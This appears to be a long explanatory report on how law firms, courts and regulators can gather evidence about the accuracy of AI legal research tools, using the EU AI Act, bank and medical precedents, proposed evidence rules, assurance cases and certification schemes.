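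A tool that a law firm uses to research a client's position, review contracts or draft a brief is not on this list, because the firm isn't a judicial authority or working for one. Court software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, isn't high-risk either. Recruitment is on the list, though, so a firm that uses AI to screen trainees may be using a high-risk system.

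The category depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A research assistant for lawyers could become high-risk if the provider also offered it to judges for deciding cases. Exceptions cover systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision.

The provider of a high-risk system has these main duties:

| Duty | What the provider must do |
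|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe the system, its development and its testing before sale, and keep the documents for ten years |
| Accuracy | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |
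| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan, and report serious incidents |

A court that uses the system also has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works.

The accuracy duty resembles what the housing practice did when it chose a 5% limit before testing its assistant, but the Act sets no limit and no minimum number of test cases. A provider could test a court research tool on 50 questions, find two failures and declare an error rate of 4%, although the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 14%. Providers of systems for the administration of justice also assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks it before sale. A court would therefore still need to ask how a provider measured the accuracy figure that the Act would require it to declare.

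These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in the administration of justice.

### Bank models and medical devices

US bank regulators have asked for evidence about models since well before generative AI. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models such as those that predict loan defaults. They expected banks to validate each model by confirming that it performed as it should for its intended use. Validators were supposed to be independent of the people who built or used the model and have enough authority to get it changed.

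Validation had three parts. Validators examined whether the model's theory, data and assumptions suited its purpose. They monitored it in use, for example by comparing it with other models. They compared its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number would usually fall between about 173 and 227, so 300 defaults would show that something was wrong with the model or that economic conditions had changed.

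Banks have a big advantage over law firms in evaluating AI systems. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so the bank learns the right answer without paying an expert to work it out. A law firm has no similar automatic way to learn that a memo left out the leading case.

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version, announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps validation, monitoring and the analysis of outcomes, and covers vendor products. But it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and the OCC promised that examiners would not criticise a bank for departing from it.

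A loan officer might therefore rely on a credit score that colleagues have validated and on a language model's summary of the borrower's accounts, which the guidance doesn't cover. An error in either could lead to a bad loan. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, and they can choose to validate the summaries too. The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

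Medical regulators usually ask manufacturers for evidence before a device goes on sale. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. For software that detects disease on scans, the FDA normally expects results from patients whose data the developers didn't use for training, including how many cases the software found and how many healthy patients it wrongly flagged. For some products, the maker also compares clinicians working with and without the software. The riskiest devices generally need clinical data on safety and effectiveness.

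A device maker has to convince the regulator, while the provider of an EU court tool certifies its own compliance. But evidence gathered before sale can overstate how well a device will work elsewhere, as Fibresolve's validation data did.

US law also exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Legal regulators take a similar approach when they accept a lawyer's review as making up for a tool's lack of testing. The trials in which doctors gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice cast doubt on whether the ability to review is enough.

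### AI output as evidence in court

Courts are more demanding when AI output is itself evidence. Suppose a prosecutor wants an expert to testify that software matched the defendant's face to a video. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the prosecutor to show that the expert used reliable methods. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges can consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors.

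The law is less clear when no expert testifies and the technician who ran the search simply reports the result. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the response as mixed. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

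The committee, which Furman chairs, then revised the draft to cover only AI. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, though the draft sets no maximum rate. Judges would also consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether others could reproduce or audit the output.

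A law firm could usefully ask the same questions about its research assistant. Part 161 doesn't require this, and its definition of court papers excludes evidence. Treating court papers and evidence differently makes some sense, because an opponent can look up the cases in a brief but can't check a face match by reading about it, though the distinction is weaker for omissions.

Without good evidence about a system, judges may have to improvise. Williams mentions a judge who tested a system's reliability while deciding a 2024 case, *Matter of Weber*. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The answers showed that Copilot was inconsistent, but three runs of one question couldn't establish an error rate.

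Rule 707 is still a proposal. The evidence committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and the judiciary's main rules committee sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The evidence committee met again on 15 October and heard from a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

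The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed an alternative, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If the officer repeated what another person had said, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out, so Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Some AI evidence would still be admitted, as some hearsay is now. Furman's committee considered the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would close the gap that allows the officer's testimony, but Rule 707 would do more to encourage parties to test the systems they rely on.

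### Does process replace evidence?

Williams argues that New York's legal institutions have adopted procedures in place of evidence that doesn't exist, and finds that the courts and bar associations keep asking for error rates they don't have. The New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable. Its AI committee questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability and accuracy.

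Policies and sign-offs are easy to audit, but they work only if the reviewer knows how much checking is enough. Training is cheap to organise, but the trainers have no error rates to teach. Specialists have no settled body of evidence to draw on either, and Williams thinks small local tests by courts and legal aid offices don't provide that evidence. A firm could write the policy, train everyone and collect every signature without learning whether its tool misses the leading case in 1% of memos or 20%.

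Williams gives *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* as an example, because the firm's policy told lawyers to verify AI output but not how much verification the tool and task required. It seems a poor example, because the lawyers didn't follow the policy they had. They didn't need an error rate to know that they should look up the cases they cited, and doing so would have exposed all six fabrications.

When errors are easy to check for, a procedure can work better than evidence about the tool. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 1,000 AI-assisted briefs cite an invented case and another 20 leave out the leading case. If the firm looks up every citation in 95% of its briefs, it will miss only about one brief with an invented case, but it will still miss all 20 omissions. Williams's argument is therefore much stronger for omissions and subtle misreadings than for the invented citations that prompted most of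 the new rules.

It also goes too far in places. Legal Research Bench and Harvey's benchmark provide much evidence about models, though little about the products and settings that a particular firm uses. A small test on a firm's own files is also evidence if someone records it properly, even if nobody else sees it. Williams is right, though, that such results don't add up to shared knowledge.

Process records are useful after something goes wrong. Williams cites NYSBA's *AI and the Courts*, in which a New York judge concludes that process evidence, such as draft histories and prompt logs, is all that courts have for now. Those records can show whether a lawyer checked a filing, which matters for discipline, but not whether the tool was reasonable to use.

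### Flexible rules and liability

Regulators have a good reason not to prescribe a particular test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest when Legal Research Bench first appeared, but by November 2026 it was 12 points behind the leader. A rule that named a benchmark or a passing score in spring would have been out of date by autumn. The SRA defends its approach by saying that firms are free to adopt new ways of working, and the New York City Bar Association kept its guidance general because the tools change so quickly.

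A rule can require testing without specifying the test. The EU AI Act requires providers to set their own thresholds in advance, and device regulators judge each product's evidence against its intended use. The SRA could expect a firm that relies on AI for high-stakes work to hold dated results for that kind of task, from its own tests or someone else's. This approach would adapt to new tools as easily as the present rules do. Small firms would need to be able to share results, or the cost of testing could keep them from using AI at all.

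Liability is another reason to let firms choose the method, since a firm that pays for its mistakes has an incentive to find out how often it makes them. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* explains that New York lawyers already face discipline for knowingly making false statements to a court, and that judges in injury and other tort cases can award up to $10,000 in fees for frivolous conduct.

This incentive depends on how many errors clients discover and successfully claim for. Suppose a firm could spend 200 hours testing a tool, at $150 an hour, and prevent 20 serious errors a year that would each cost a client $10,000. The test costs $30,000 and saves clients $200,000. But if clients would have successfully claimed for only one error in 20, the firm saves just $10,000 in compensation and loses money by testing. Testing would pay only if clients would otherwise have recovered their losses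 from more than 15% of the errors.

Fear of sanctions or bad publicity could push firms to test their AI tools, but mostly for errors that others can easily see. A firm worried about sanctions has a strong reason to buy a citation checker but much less reason to look for missing arguments. Some firms may prefer not to know their error rate, because a client could later use a bad test result against them. Even the large UK audit firms, which have a specialist regulator and a lot to lose from a failed audit, didn't measure their tools' effect on quality.

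Liability also puts pressure on people who may be unable to test the tools they use. Someone representing themselves in court can't test a tool on 300 cases, whatever the penalty for filing a false citation. The vendor could run one test for all its customers, but the SRA and the New York courts regulate the people who use legal AI, not the companies that sell it. Until that changes, law firms will have to make it a condition of purchase that the vendor supplies test results for the version they will use.

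## Assurance cases and the documents behind them

A firm has to decide whether those test results, together with its own trial of reviewers, its contract and its log of errors, justify using the tool. An assurance case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its author starts with one claim about that use, divides it into smaller claims, and sets out the evidence for each, the assumptions behind it and any remaining doubts.

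### From nuclear reactors to machine learning

Engineers developed assurance cases for systems that can kill people. They call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough factory and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval.

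The argument in an assurance case usually starts from the risks. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that whoever writes the case has to show that people have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them. A compliance-based approach instead assumes that a technology is safe if its maker followed certain technical standards.

Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The author first defines which pump the claim covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means (each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable). The author then divides the claim into three, one for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The author keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly.

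The logic comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the parts of an everyday argument in the 1950s. Suppose a law firm tests a research assistant on 400 questions:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant makes a serious error in at most 4% of drafts |
| Data | It made 8 serious errors in 400 test questions |
| Warrant (why the data support the claim) | The firm drew the questions at random from last year's work |
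| Backing (why the warrant holds) | The firm's records show that the mix of questions hardly changes from year to year |
| Qualifier | With 95% confidence |
| Rebuttal | Unless the law or the model has changed since the test |

A vendor's brochure typically contains a claim and some data. Most problems with vendor benchmarks are in the warrant, the reasoning that connects the data to the claim, because the test questions may have little in common with the buyer's work.

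*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), adapts safety cases to machine learning. It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers produce evidence and part of the argument at every stage, and return to an earlier stage if the evidence is bad.

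The requirements start with what the whole system has to do. A self-driving car might have to locate pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing, which could mean that any box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. How accurate a cancer-screening model must be also depends partly on how closely a clinician checks its output, and the assurance case has to allow for automation bias.

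AMLAS only partly suits a law firm. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and whose developers control the training data, while a firm that buys an AI research assistant usually sees neither the data nor the training. The firm can still define the use, set requirements, test the product and check how it works in the office. The full process also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a single pedestrian detector, reports an output of 34 pieces of safety evidence.

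### Clinical safety cases in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already requires safety cases for ordinary software through two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, which have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce the clinical risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires the hospital or other organisation that deploys it to do the same for its own circumstances. Each must produce a safety case and have a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety.

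Suppose a hospital buys software that summarises patients' notes. The manufacturer would assess the risk that a summary omits an allergy, and the hospital would assess what happens when staff on a busy ward read only the summary. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own.

The standards also cover products that are not medical devices. Concentric Health's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* shows what a vendor can disclose about such a product. It links to the safety case report and the hazard log, and names the clinical safety officer, a doctor who is also the company's co-founder and chief executive. A buyer can read all this before signing a contract, but might want someone with less at stake in the company to check the risk assessment.

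Most NHS organisations don't seem to follow the standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and counted 14,747 deployments of digital tools. Where the organisations supplied relevant data, 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, 25.6% had both, which is higher than the overall share, so organisations with many tools probably did worse than those with few.

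Some of the replies help explain this. One organisation didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because it thought suppliers should provide it by default. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when someone was changing them. No central body monitors compliance. But 13 organisations reported both safety cases for every tool, including one with 50 tools, so the standards can be met.

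Whether a tool has a safety case doesn't show whether it is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues didn't assess the quality of safety cases, but they mention some that were barely altered templates or copies from other organisations. Safety officers typically get only 9 to 12 hours of training. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* is now under way, and Oskrochi and colleagues want the new standards to include outside accountability and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases.

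### A worked case for a legal research assistant

Legal regulators have no equivalent of these standards, but a firm can use the same division of work. Suppose the employment team at an English law firm writes 1,000 research notes a year on unfair dismissal. Its top claim is:

*Supervised solicitors may use the assistant, in its current configuration, to write first drafts of research notes on unfair dismissal.*

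The team defines its terms before testing anything. "Supervised" means that a second solicitor who knows the field reads the note and its sources before anyone relies on it. The claim excludes court documents, advice that goes straight to clients and every other area of law. The team considers the use acceptable if no more than 15 notes a year get past review with a serious error. If the assistant makes such errors in at most 4% of drafts and reviewers catch at least 65% of them, about 14 will get through:

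1,000 × 4% × 35% = 14

These two limits become sub-claims, and the team adds three more:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: at most 4% of drafts contain a serious error | 8 serious errors in 400 past questions, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.9% | The vendor has replaced the model since the test |
| Consistency: the advice changes only when the facts or the law do | 50 questions run five times each, then reworded, then run with one decisive fact changed | Two runs give different time limits for the same claim |
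| Catch rate: reviewers find at least 65% of serious errors | Reviewers found 75 of 100 planted errors, with an interval of 66% to 82% | Reviewers miss most of the kinds of error the assistant actually makes |
| Confidentiality: no client's information reaches another client's matter or trains a model | Contract terms, a list of everyone who handles the data, and a search for an invented client's details from another matter | The search finds the invented client |
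| Monitoring: the team would notice a serious decline and stop | A written plan, recent graded samples and a rehearsal of switching the assistant off | Nobody has graded a sample for three months |

The accuracy and catch-rate tests both pass, but suppose a colleague whose job is to challenge the case sorts the errors by kind. Reviewers caught 66 of the 70 planted errors that were visible in the text, but only 9 of the 30 that were omissions. In the accuracy test, six of the assistant's eight serious errors were omissions. With that mix, reviewers would miss about 54% of serious errors, compared with the 25% of planted errors they missed. At an error rate of 4%, about 22 bad notes a year would get through review.

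Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without proving the claim false. At the measured error rate of 2%, only about 11 bad notes would get through. A direct rebuttal would be evidence that the claim is wrong, such as 20 bad notes found in last year's files. In either case, the team can't approve the assistant yet.

The team could have reviewers search for the leading authorities themselves before they read the draft, then repeat the trial. If reviewers then caught 21 of 30 omissions, about 10 bad notes a year would get through even at an error rate of 4%. But if each search took 20 minutes, the searches would take about 330 hours a year. That might be more time than the assistant saves, in which case the team should drop the assistant.

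The team should write its assumptions and remaining doubts next to the claims they affect. It assumes next year's questions will resemble last year's. It has some doubt about the catch rate, because reviewers who know about a trial are probably more careful than usual, and the mix of errors comes from only eight examples. Hawkins recommends keeping such reasons for trusting the evidence separate from the main argument about risk, so that readers can follow that argument.

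The team shouldn't turn all this into one figure, such as 93% confidence in the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method for calculating such figures gives trustworthy results in practice. The figure would also have to account for the chance that the team overlooked a risk, which nobody has measured.

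### The file a deployer should hold

The argument can fit on two or three pages if it refers to other documents for the details. The firm needs ten of these documents, and some depend on information that only the vendor has. In the table, a use is low-risk if it involves no client information, nobody relies on the output for legal advice, and errors are easy to see. An example is suggesting titles for internal training slides.

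| Document | Who produces it | What to put in the contract if the vendor won't disclose | For a low-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | Deployer | A written statement of the tasks and jurisdictions the vendor designed the product for | One sentence |
| Configuration record | Vendor for the model and data sources, deployer for its own settings | A version label that changes whenever the model, search or built-in instructions change | Product name and date |
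| Test report with intervals | Vendor for general tests, deployer for tests on its own files | The right to test the product and share the results | Not needed; try a few examples |
| Known failures | Both | A duty to tell customers promptly about serious errors that others have found | Not needed |
| User instructions | Vendor for the product, deployer for its own rules | A list of the checks the product runs, such as whether it verifies citations | A few lines |
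| Review procedure | Deployer | Access to the full text of every source cited | Not needed |
| Monitoring plan | Deployer | Access to logs of the firm's own questions, answers and retrieved sources | Not needed |
| Incident log | Deployer | Help with investigations, and a minimum period for keeping logs | The firm's general log |
| Change log | Vendor for the product, deployer for its settings and decisions | Notice of model changes, and the right to stop using and paying for the product during retesting | Not needed |
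| Named owner | Deployer | A named contact at the vendor | One name |

The owner should have the authority to switch the tool off and should check whether a low-risk use has changed. For example, if a trainee starts pasting client emails into the tool that suggests slide titles, the firm needs either the other documents or a rule against doing so.

Vendors may have good reasons to keep some information secret. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what outside assessors might need, from training data and model parameters to records of updates and repairs. It also notes that companies worry about commercial confidentiality and security. A law firm doesn't need most of the technical details, since it can measure accuracy by grading the system's answers.

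Confidentiality is much harder to test from outside. The search for an invented client might expose a leak between two matters, but it can't show whether the vendor's subcontractor keeps copies of the firm's questions. The contract should therefore ban training on client information, limit how long anyone may keep it, name the subcontractors, and let an independent assessor check all this under a duty of secrecy. If the vendor won't let even the assessor check, the firm should keep client information out of the product.

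A small firm may have little power to negotiate with a vendor, but its best chance is before it signs the contract. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it, which makes procurement one of the most important points of control. Firms could also agree on a common set of terms, so that a vendor receives the same request from many customers.

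### Do assurance cases justify decisions already made?

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's base took no part in it, and few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the one that caused the fire, still needed proper attention when officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases tended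 to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a similar criticism. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them, especially if they start after the system is finished, when changing it would be expensive. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying research has shown that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. A law firm that has already paid for 200 licences would be under the same pressure to find favourable evidence.

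Hawkins's method addresses this by requiring the author to look for reasons why each step of the argument might be wrong before going on to the next. An independent reviewer later examines the whole case. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He still considers them invaluable when people use them properly.

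These replies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, admit that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". This is a notable concession because all three work at York, where researchers helped develop the method. They add that most other safety activities are equally untested, and that the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives.

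One alternative, a standard that sets out exactly what to do, may well be better for a mature technology, but nobody has written one for legal research assistants. In the meantime, a firm can take two easy precautions. It can write down the findings that would defeat each claim before it runs the tests, and it can ask someone who loses nothing if the firm drops the tool to challenge the case. In the worked case, the test results alone would have led the team to approve the assistant.

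### Can they become paperwork?

MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Haddon-Cave found the same in safety cases for military aircraft, which were often long, obscure and written by consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft. These safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and many went unused after completion.

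He recommends that safety cases be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and written by the organisation itself, with a major role for the people who use the equipment. In the employment team, the solicitors who review the notes would therefore help write the safety case, because they know that nobody opens the cited cases on a Friday afternoon.

Every document in the file should also affect some decision. There is little point in keeping an incident log, for example, if no entry could ever lead the team to change the review procedure or stop using the tool. The team should spend most of its time on testing and checking. Grading 400 answers takes weeks, but writing up the argument should take a day or two.

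### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Vendors sometimes offer a certificate in place of this evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. According to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. A separate standard, described in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets rules for the bodies that issue the certificates, including how to calculate the length of an audit.

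The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether its products are accurate. A vendor could have a named person responsible for accuracy, a procedure for handling complaints and a regular review of both, and still sell an assistant that gets one in ten unfair dismissal questions wrong. The certificate is evidence that the vendor will probably keep a change log and respond to incidents, so it could support the monitoring sub-claim a little, but not the sub-claims about accuracy, consistency or catch rate.

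Buyers should also read the certificate's scope. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so a certificate could cover a vendor's customer service team but not the people who build its research assistant.

It also matters who issued the certificate. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. In September 2025 it reported that a first group of seven bodies was close to completing its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that BSI was the first body to be accredited for the standard.

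Some newer certificates include tests of a particular system. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned the AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations and planted instructions. KPMG already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a customer can learn more about this product from AIUC-1. A law firm would still want to know how many of the tests resembled its own work. If 90 of the 900 were about hallucinations and the system passed them all, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, even on questions just like those in the test.

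### Who can assess an AI system from outside?

An outside assessor could do what the employment team's sceptical colleague did, with less pressure from inside the firm. But the flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, so having one is no guarantee. The market for AI assessors is also young. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but said the quality of their services was unclear and technical standards were still developing. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no accredited organisation issued them.

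The government decided to start by creating a profession of AI assessors, and in June 2026 it launched a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's tasks for the first year include writing a voluntary code of ethics and describing the skills that assessors need. techUK's *One year on* reports that both are still in progress, as is a list of the information that developers should give to assessors. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, so law firms won't be able to use this work to decide which AI research assistant to buy, even when it is finished.

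California adopted two laws on AI assurance in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that one creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and the other sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating those organisations.

Later that month, the White House and several large AI companies agreed on an accord under which developers should have outsiders assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this or what counts as independent. An assessor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The objection is sound, although Desai would gain from stricter rules because she runs a company that sells AI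 assessments and was in the first UKAS group.

Better rules for assessors wouldn't solve the problem of how to test AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. The same group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

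A firm can follow Haddon-Cave's advice to write the case in-house and still use an outsider. The people who use the assistant write the case, and the outsider tries to refute it. Before paying for an assessment or relying on one the vendor bought, the firm should find out who paid for it, whether the assessor helped design the product, which version and tasks the assessment covered, and what it left out. The firm should also get the full report, including the failures. If the vendor will share only the certificate, the firm should treat the accuracy claim as untested and grade some answers itself.
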